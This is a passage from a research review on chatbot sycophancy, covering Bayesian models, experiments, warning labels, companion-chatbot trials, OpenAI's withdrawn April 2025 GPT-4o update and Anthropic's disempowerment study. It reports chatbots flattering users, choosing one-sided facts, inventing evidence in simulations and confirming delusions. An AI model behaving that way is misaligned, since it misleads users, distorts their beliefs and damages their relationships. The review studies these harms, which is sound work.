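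All of this concerns chatbots instructed to flatter, and ordinary ones may have less effect. Iyer reports that GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which the researchers had not expected. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions (2026)* studied a chatbot that was measurably sycophantic in its normal state. After talking to it, people who had begun by leaning towards opposite choices gave more similar estimates of what others would choose, though the gap narrowed by only 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that participants learned something about other people from the chat. A chatbot that leans towards its user may still bring in outside views, and that may be enough to offset part of the lean.

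### Five agreements

Suppose Martin is 60% sure that his friends invite him only out of pity. He tells a chatbot about a time when they seemed to be laughing at him, and it agrees that this looks like pity. Over the next few weeks he describes four more occasions, and it agrees each time.

How much surer Martin should be after the chatbot agrees with him depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the chatbot was to agree if he was right than if he was wrong. Under Bayes' rule, each agreement multiplies his odds of being right by this ratio. Being 60% sure means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If Martin thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when he is right as when he is wrong, five agreements multiply his odds by 2 five times, which is 32. His odds are now 48 to 1, so he is about 98% sure.

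If the chatbot agrees with whatever he tells it, though, it would have been just as likely to agree if he were wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1, so its five agreements are not evidence that he is right, and he should still be 60% sure.

Martin may be less trusting than that. Suppose he knows that chatbots flatter people and assumes the chatbot is only 1.2 times as likely to agree with him when he is right as when he is wrong.

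| Agreements so far | Counting each as 2 | Counting each as 1.2 | Correct for a chatbot that always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 64% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 68% | 60% |
| 3 | 92% | 72% | 60% |
| 4 | 96% | 76% | 60% |
| 5 | 98% | 79% | 60% |

He still ends up at 79%. Discounting has only slowed him down, and after nineteen agreements he would reach 98%. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for four months can easily hear that many.

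Martin's discount is also reasonable given what he believes. Suppose an honest adviser would agree with him two times in three if he were right and one time in three if he were wrong, a ratio of 2. If Martin thinks four in seven of the chatbot's replies are automatic agreement and the rest are honest, the correct ratio is 1.2. On those assumptions, he should also expect five agreements in a row about 35% of the time, so the run should not alarm him. His only mistake is believing that some of the replies are honest, when all of them are automatic agreement.

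If Martin had started out 60% sure that his friends were fond of him, the chatbot would have agreed with that too, and he would have become just as certain that they were. He could test this by telling the chatbot, as if he meant it, that his friends obviously like him. If it agreed, he would know that its earlier agreement was little evidence of how they felt. Few people think of doing this, because it means arguing against their own view in a conversation that seems to be going well.

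### True examples and a wrong guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes the problem more generally. A person sees some data, d₀, forms a guess, h\*, about the rule behind it, then shares the guess with a chatbot and asks for more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot draws its next example from those that would turn up if the guess were true, rather than from the world, as an unbiased source would. The person doesn't know this, so they update on the new example, d₁, by Bayes' rule as if it came from the world.

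Batista and Griffiths show that if different people voice each guess in proportion to how plausible it was to begin with, the average belief after the chatbot's example equals the average belief before it:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Of a hundred people in Martin's position, sixty might tell the chatbot that their friends pity them and forty that their friends don't. After many conversations, both groups would be much surer, but the split would still be sixty to forty. No one would have learned anything about their friends, although each person would have the experience of gathering evidence and seeing it fit.

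To test this, they adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to guess it. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed two more sequences, and after each one people guessed again and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people first guess something narrower, such as numbers going up by two. A flattering chatbot could offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both the narrow guess and the real rule.

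| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even-number sequences at random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 produced without instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Another group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking and make them feel clever, but given no instructions about sequences. In that group 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate for the ordinary chatbot. With about a hundred people per group, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that praise kept people from finding the rule. The ordinary chatbot's choice of examples is a more likely explanation, and it agrees with what Rathje and colleagues found about one-sided facts.

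Some of the comparisons are weak. People's success at finding the rule did not differ significantly between sequences that fitted their guesses and sequences that contradicted them, and people using the ordinary chatbot did only narrowly worse than those using the contradicting one. The large gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences came from an exploratory analysis. The puzzle was also abstract, took a median of 5.4 minutes and paid $1.10, so people had little pride at stake.

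The people who did best had the most discouraging time. Their confidence fell by more than half of the scale on average, and 16.1% of their group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the people whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If someone had asked everyone halfway through whether the chatbot was helpful, the people it was helping least would probably have been the happiest with it.

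Batista and Griffiths found that a chatbot with no instructions to flatter had a harmful effect, whereas Rathje and colleagues found that such a chatbot had no significant effect on extremity. The difference may come from the tasks. An unprompted chatbot that discusses gun control is likely to mention both sides because both are familiar. In the number puzzle, nothing prompted the chatbot to produce a sequence that would contradict the person's guess. Private suspicions, such as Martin's doubt that his friends are fond of him, are more like the puzzle because nobody has published the case for the other side.

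### Does it help to know?

Martin misjudged his chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether a user who knew about sycophancy would be safe. The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe, and starts undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps.

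1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side with the probability that she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points the right way three times in five.
3. With probability π, the chatbot picks whatever reply will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, and makes up evidence if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
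4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. When she believed the chatbot was impartial, this almost never happened at π = 0, happened significantly more often at π = 0.1, and happened in half of all conversations at π = 1. At π = 1, the chatbot gives her no information about the world, and her first remark decides the outcome. Chandra and colleagues cite another group's measurement of 50% to 70% for current models as an order-of-magnitude estimate of π.

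The user in this first simulation is "ideal" only in that she does the arithmetic correctly. She is wrong about the chatbot, as Martin was, so it is not very surprising that she reaches wrong conclusions. The two remedies that the researchers tried next are more informative.

Preventing the chatbot from making anything up lowered the rate of false certainty but did not eliminate it, because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which true things to mention. If a user says she has doubts about the flu jab, and the day's true headlines are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that a child had a severe allergic reaction, the chatbot will tell her about the child and omit the study.

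Then they gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot worked, except how often it flattered her (π), which she had to work out as she went. The rate of false certainty was much lower, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 it stayed significantly above the rate for an impartial chatbot, because occasional flattery is harder to detect. At higher values of π the rate fell, because she could tell that the chatbot was agreeing with everything, ignored it, and stayed undecided. With both remedies combined, the truthful chatbot misled the informed user more often than the one that made things up, probably because selected truths are harder to detect than fabrications.

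The informed user remains vulnerable, as Chandra and colleagues say, but her risk has a low upper limit. Under Bayesian updating, someone who starts undecided and whose assumptions about the source are correct will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters at scale, and quote Sam Altman of OpenAI: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

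Real users are in a worse position than the simulated one, who doesn't get tired or hope for a particular answer, and who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies. Brooks noticed ChatGPT's flattery but kept talking to it. Chandra and colleagues describe another such user, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family and took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice. He kept using the chatbot even after he began to suspect it was sycophantic.

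Some people notice sycophancy and don't mind it. In the studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some participants grew sceptical of a chatbot that always agreed, as they would of a yes-man. Others accepted it, and one said that the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". That person noticed the flattery, and any harm it does is one they endorse.

### Warning labels

Legislators in California and New York have considered rules that would put warnings on chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three such warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In a preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest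 banner said only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one also warned that the chatbot might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The table gives the difference each banner made, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's integrity | Perceived objectivity | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
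|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is AI | no significant change | no significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, and this does harm | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two stronger banners significantly lowered trust and perceived objectivity, but no banner significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them, and so may give "a false sense of protection".

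With the labels, perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 and feeling in the right fell by 0.09. These drops are nearly the same size, though only one was statistically significant. The researchers had said in advance that they would count a label as having no meaningful benefit only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For feeling in the right, the intervals around the two stronger labels run to 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. It is safer to conclude that the labels had very little effect. In the earlier live chats, by comparison, approval left people feeling more in the right than disapproval did, by a full point on a seven-point scale.

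Warning banners probably do little to help. The banners in this experiment did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that much of the influence on personal quarrels comes through those feelings. Rathje and colleagues identified a different route in politics, one-sided facts, and both may exist. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them, which psychologists call the third-person effect, so each reader can assume that a general warning applies to somebody else. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which warnings failed to stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident about politics, and older research in which flattery worked on people who knew it was insincere.

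A banner is a weak way to inform users, however, because it tells everyone the same thing, and people in this experiment saw it for one conversation. Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps more to show people the chatbot agreeing with the opposite of what they just told it, which is closer to what brought Brooks out.

Changing the conversation may work better than commenting on it. A working paper by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in Fortune (2026), found that a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. Users can do something similar themselves, as Brooks did when he finally asked Gemini a neutral question. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could bring in several points of view, or interview people about their situation before validating them. But many users may not want this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human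 interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people given a choice picked the sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

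## Do users' reports stay reliable over weeks of use?

Most experiments on flattery last for one conversation, but Martin has been talking to his chatbot for four months. If his friends ask how he feels after an evening with it, he can give a momentary report by paying attention to himself. If they ask whether he is less lonely than he was four months ago, and whether the chatbot is the reason, he has to give comparative reports, which are harder. He has to remember how lonely he was, and to identify the cause he would have to know how the same four months would have gone without the chatbot. Trials that follow people for weeks can check both kinds of report, because researchers collect ratings as they go and compare groups randomly assigned to different chatbots or none.

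### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. One version had instructions to agree with users and support their views, and a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because the model tended to validate users even without instructions, the researchers ran the neutral replies through it a second time to remove affirming language. Cheng and colleagues had compared approval with disapproval, but this comparison was with neutral replies, so a difference between the groups comes from agreement alone.

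In an early study, 228 people rated the support they would want in a personal dilemma. They valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from people than from AI, and information about equally from both. Another 391 people each discussed a dilemma with one of the chatbots. They rated the agreeable version higher than the neutral one for emotional support and recognition, but not for information. In the next study, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, talked to a chatbot, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expected to have to work slightly harder to be understood by that person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (0.26).

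In the three-week trial, researchers gave 1,364 people an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about situations in which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots remembered nothing between conversations. Even so, people felt better understood by the agreeable version than by the neutral one from the start. Their sense of being understood, the only session rating that rose, also grew faster with the agreeable version.

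| Measure over the three weeks | Agreeable chatbot compared with neutral | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | Smaller by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| How much better people understand them than the chatbot does | 0.13 points instead of 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a 7-point scale | 0.20 |
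| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) | No significant difference | 0.01 |

These effects are small. Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than one with the agreeable chatbot about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The satisfaction result is also less certain than the table suggests. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, and only one of their four primary outcomes, the preference for advisers, changed. The satisfaction figures compare the agreeable chatbot with the neutral one, so we can't tell from them whether its users ended up less satisfied than people with no chatbot. Like Chandra and colleagues, the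 researchers argue that small effects matter at scale.

People in the agreeable group enjoyed other people's company less, even though they spent as much time with others as before and felt no less understood by them. The researchers think that a chatbot that understands you without effort raises the standard by which you judge everyone else. In their analysis, the narrower gap between feeling understood by people and by the chatbot accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This is only suggestive, because researchers can't randomly assign the size of that gap. They also tested whether the chatbot's agreement makes people blame whoever they are in conflict with, and found no sign of this among 1,099 people after a single conversation.

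If the raised standard is the right explanation, people can draw the wrong conclusion from their own truthful reports about their friends. Martin might say truthfully that Thursdays at the pub leave him flat and conclude that his friends have become worse company, when they haven't changed and he has started comparing them with something else.

People still seem to prefer an agreeable chatbot after trying the alternatives. In the fifth study, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. The study therefore measures first impressions, which might change after three weeks with a chatbot.

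### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, which means feeling a pull to go back to it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette he no longer enjoys. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a month with a warm chatbot can make liking and wanting diverge. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model seek a relationship with users more or less strongly by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts its internal activity in a chosen direction. At its warmest, the model joked, claimed feelings and talked about its own life, while at its coldest it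 was formal. The trial varied warmth rather than agreement with users, so it only partly bears on flattery.

After each session, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. At first they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more so. Participants also rated each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this sadness rose by about 2 points a week, slightly faster with the warm versions. People who had talked to a warm version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

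Liking and wanting diverged on average, but it is less clear how often they diverged within one person. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23.0% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. By their figures, wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both. The actual share was lower, and in most people liking and wanting rose or fell together.

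The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern of wanting more and liking less. When the warm chatbot also discussed emotional matters, it was one more for every 11 people. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. That sadness doesn't necessarily mean they were addicted, since people can also be sad to leave a job they had stopped enjoying.

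The researchers also looked at what participants did. At the end, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to it only once. But people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, so much of this may be politeness towards something they had talked to for a month.

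Participants' momentary reports hold up well in this trial. People's ratings fell as they lost interest, and they did not rate the warm versions as more helpful than the cold ones. But participants could not tell from these reports whether the month had done them any good. They felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, yet by the end the two groups did not differ on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being. People who had discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 standard deviations worse on emotional health than people who had discussed politics. Nobody could notice a difference that small in their own life, especially with no experience of the other condition to compare.

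People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week in Kirk and colleagues' trial but rose in the three-week sycophancy trial. The trials used different chatbots and questions, and half the British participants were discussing government policy, where being understood matters less. Neither trial's results show which of these differences matters.

### When people are right that a chatbot helped

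People who say that a chatbot comforts them can be right. In the working paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues asked people to spend fifteen minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the stranger. It did not change significantly after YouTube, and it rose among people who did nothing. The groups were small (37 to 58 people) because the researchers excluded about half of those they recruited, mostly over a confusing check question. They report that the results hold without those exclusions.

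People who talked to the chatbot had expected less relief than they got. So users do not always misjudge in the chatbot's favour.

In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, a chatbot told to be caring lowered loneliness by 8.7 points in fifteen minutes, while a formal assistant on the same model lowered it by 2.1. A chatbot that could only do sums, unit conversions and grammar made no difference. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the caring manner is very likely what helped. Participants might have guessed the study's purpose because they answered the same questions about loneliness before and after, so De Freitas and colleagues ran a further study that asked only afterwards, and found the effect again.

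Their week-long experiment shows a limit to how reliable such reports are. Each day, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot and rated their loneliness before and after the session, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The chatbot users felt less lonely after every session, with an average drop from 36.6 to 30.7. Their loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but so did the loneliness of the people without a chatbot. The researchers suggest this may be because a daily questionnaire feels like somebody checking in.

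On the last day, the researchers asked the chatbot users how much the chatbot had helped with their loneliness over the seven days. A user would have been right to say that each session helped. But if she answered by comparing the last day with the first, she would have credited the chatbot with an improvement that people without one also had.

The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day, either. Over the week, the chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session. The group without a chatbot averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. The comparison is rough because the second group answered only once a day, but it doesn't show that the chatbot users started each day less lonely.

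Longer trials have had similar results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the study found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or in relationships with family and friends. The chatbot group did report a growing wish to connect with other people during the first two weeks, which is some evidence against the fear that chatbots simply replace human company.

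A user can also correctly report that a chatbot helped without knowing what would have helped more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion chatbot did. The people had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2021 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, which then ran on much weaker models than today's. Thirty of them wrote, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nearly two-thirds described at least one benefit. Most did not say how the app had affected their relationships with people, but among those who did, about three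 times as many said it had stimulated those relationships as said it had displaced them.

This survey cannot show how common such benefits are. The researchers recruited from the app's own list of users and accepted only people who had used it for more than a month, so anyone who tried it, disliked it and soon left is missing. They had no comparison group of non-users, and they warn of selection bias. But the thirty reports deserve more weight than a general statement that an app has been good for someone, because a person who remembers what she was about to do one night, and what she did instead, does not have to compare her average mood in two seasons. She can't be certain that she wouldn't have phoned a friend if she hadn't had the app, but that is a weak reason to dismiss her account.

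### What caused the change?

Even researchers with complete records find it hard to judge whether a chatbot caused a change in its users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks, by text or by voice, on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as the researchers point out. A participant who felt less lonely in the fourth week could not have ruled out those explanations either.

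People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial does not show whether talking for longer made people lonely or people having a lonely month talked for longer. Usage was also low: participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user under 28, while Allan Brooks spent more than ten hours a day.

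The researchers randomly assigned topics and whether people used text or voice. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than people who chose their own topics. A single question about whether the chatbot was good for them would have mixed these two effects. People who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although this advantage faded with heavier use.

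Users can also be wrong about why a chatbot feels close to them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had information about the user, from earlier conversations or a survey, and others started afresh each time. Changes in how competent, useful and close people found the chatbot came mostly from repeated use rather than from what it knew about them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, even people whose chatbot had no access to past conversations rated the warm versions 13 points out of 100 higher for personalisation than the cold ones. So if Martin says he feels close to his chatbot because it has got to know him, he may be wrong about the reason.

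Evidence over longer periods is thinner. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users saw less of other people. The researchers could correct for the missing responses only statistically. They also didn't assign people to keep using the app or to stop, so growing unhappiness could have led people to keep using it.

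One way to measure a chatbot's effect on its users is to have them stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked their access. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for work. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported more in-person contact. Their mood and general well-being did not differ significantly. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. Participants' expectations may explain some of the effect, since they knew how long they had been asked to abstain.

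The researchers also asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. People described an improvement in 41.5% of the answers and little or no change in 42.3%. Those who reported little or no change may have been right, because the ban could have left many people unaffected and still had an average effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. But someone whose loneliness fell by that much could easily have missed it and given the same answer.

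## Why do ratings, usage figures and complaints miss the harm?

Chatbot companies can compare random groups of users much as these researchers did, and with far more people. But the researchers asked about loneliness and time with friends, while companies mostly measure whether people liked the answers and came back. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that did well on those measures, then withdrew it within days.

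### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, for example on whether they are correct, safe or liked by users. For this update, the engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded afterwards that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

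Suppose, for illustration, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and the thumbs signal for 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Engineers could therefore make a chatbot more flattering without meaning to, by giving more weight to what users liked.

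Before launch, OpenAI put the new version through fixed tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat, and through safety tests that focused mostly on malicious use. Experienced staff also talked to it to get a feel for its behaviour, which the company calls a vibe check. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test that recorded thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage. OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy itself.

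The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and has since called that the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had A/B tested versions of ChatGPT, and staff called the winning one HH. According to four employees, users in the test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people in over-the-top language.

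The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem before launch and the company still relied on the numbers.

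OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that it was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to tone down the praise, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, from late March, which staff called GG.

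But GG flattered people too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the update's gains in maths, science and coding. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi eight days after OpenAI began returning to GG, so GG was probably the version that told him he had invented a new branch of mathematics.

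OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over staff concerns even when A/B results look good. That seems sensible, though one correct hunch doesn't show that hunches are usually more reliable than user data. The company does not say how often its testers have felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine.

### Why users caught it

Users spotted HH's flattery within a day or so and did better than the fixed tests, which is some reason to trust them. But this doesn't explain why users in the A/B test had liked the same version.

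The A/B test may have been accurate about the average user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's most vocal users. A new version can please nine people slightly and infuriate a tenth, who barely affects the average but can complain publicly by posting a screenshot.

People may also tire of flattery. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the month-long British trial, people similarly came to find the warm chatbots less engaging. Growing tired of flattery can only be part of the explanation, because the public turned against HH in less than a weekend.

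A third possibility is that the release let users compare their conversations. Someone in an A/B test sees only the praise he receives. After the launch, he could go online and find that the chatbot praised other users just as lavishly.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, which analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025, also describes people spotting sycophancy by making comparisons. Some recognised the stock praise that opened every answer. Others asked about things they already knew well. One start-up founder deliberately gave ChatGPT weak business ideas, and it backed every one. Some put the same question to a different chatbot, and some noticed that the answer reversed when they reworded the question.

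Martin could do some of this with his stories, for instance by submitting a deliberately bad one. He would find it harder with his suspicion that his friends pity him, because he has no independent knowledge to check the answer against. Memories of earlier versions aren't a reliable standard either. One Reddit user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May became too agreeable, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

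People also dislike some forms of flattery more than others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, developed over four studies. One component, Excitement, was associated with positive perceptions of the chatbot, but another, Obsequiousness, was not. A developer who responds to complaints by removing the grovelling and keeping the enthusiasm may satisfy most of the people who complained. The chatbot could still take the user's side in every quarrel or mention only the facts that suit the user, and in the experiments described earlier those habits accounted for much of the change in people's views.

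### Ratings of the riskiest conversations

An A/B test measures what people think of a whole version of a chatbot, including many conversations about routine tasks such as spreadsheets. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto studied how people rate the conversations most likely to mislead them.

The researchers define disempowerment as having false beliefs, making value judgements that are not one's own, or acting against one's own values. A transcript seldom shows whether any of these has happened, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has the potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion. It has the potential to distort value judgements if the user lets the chatbot make her moral judgements, and actions if she lets it make or script decisions that depend on her values.

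The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard, because a grader that rated every conversation mild would be within one level whenever the human had not chosen severe.

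The researchers then graded more than 500,000 Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Rating a conversation shares its text with Anthropic. The table compares the proportion of thumbs-up ratings with the baseline for the whole rated sample.

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential, December sample | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs that the distortion had happened |
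|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

The severe rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, about 8%. The researchers estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

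The first row of the table is the most worrying. In a group of about 50 cases from December, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs and appeared to have acted on them. They sent confrontational messages, ended relationships and cancelled subscriptions, and some lost money or got into legal trouble. They told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes", and most kept their false beliefs. In the rated sample, conversations with signs of adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

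Most of the regrets are about messages people had sent. In another group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners and relatives texts that Claude had drafted or coached them in writing. Many wrote "I regretted it instantly" or something similar, sometimes after the other person had blocked them.

Users gave distorted actions low ratings, but the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and they say this explains the ratings. Someone who sent a message that betrayed her values and was pleased with it would probably not have been counted. The ratings therefore suggest that people use the thumbs-down button once they have noticed a harm, but they don't show how many people never notice.

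Researchers also miss any regret that users keep to themselves or express outside the conversations being studied. A man whose marriage suffers after he sends a message may never return to the chatbot conversation to say so. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs of distorted actions. Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably lower bounds. They found no such signs for value judgements in that sample, but they do not take this as evidence that no one's values had shifted.

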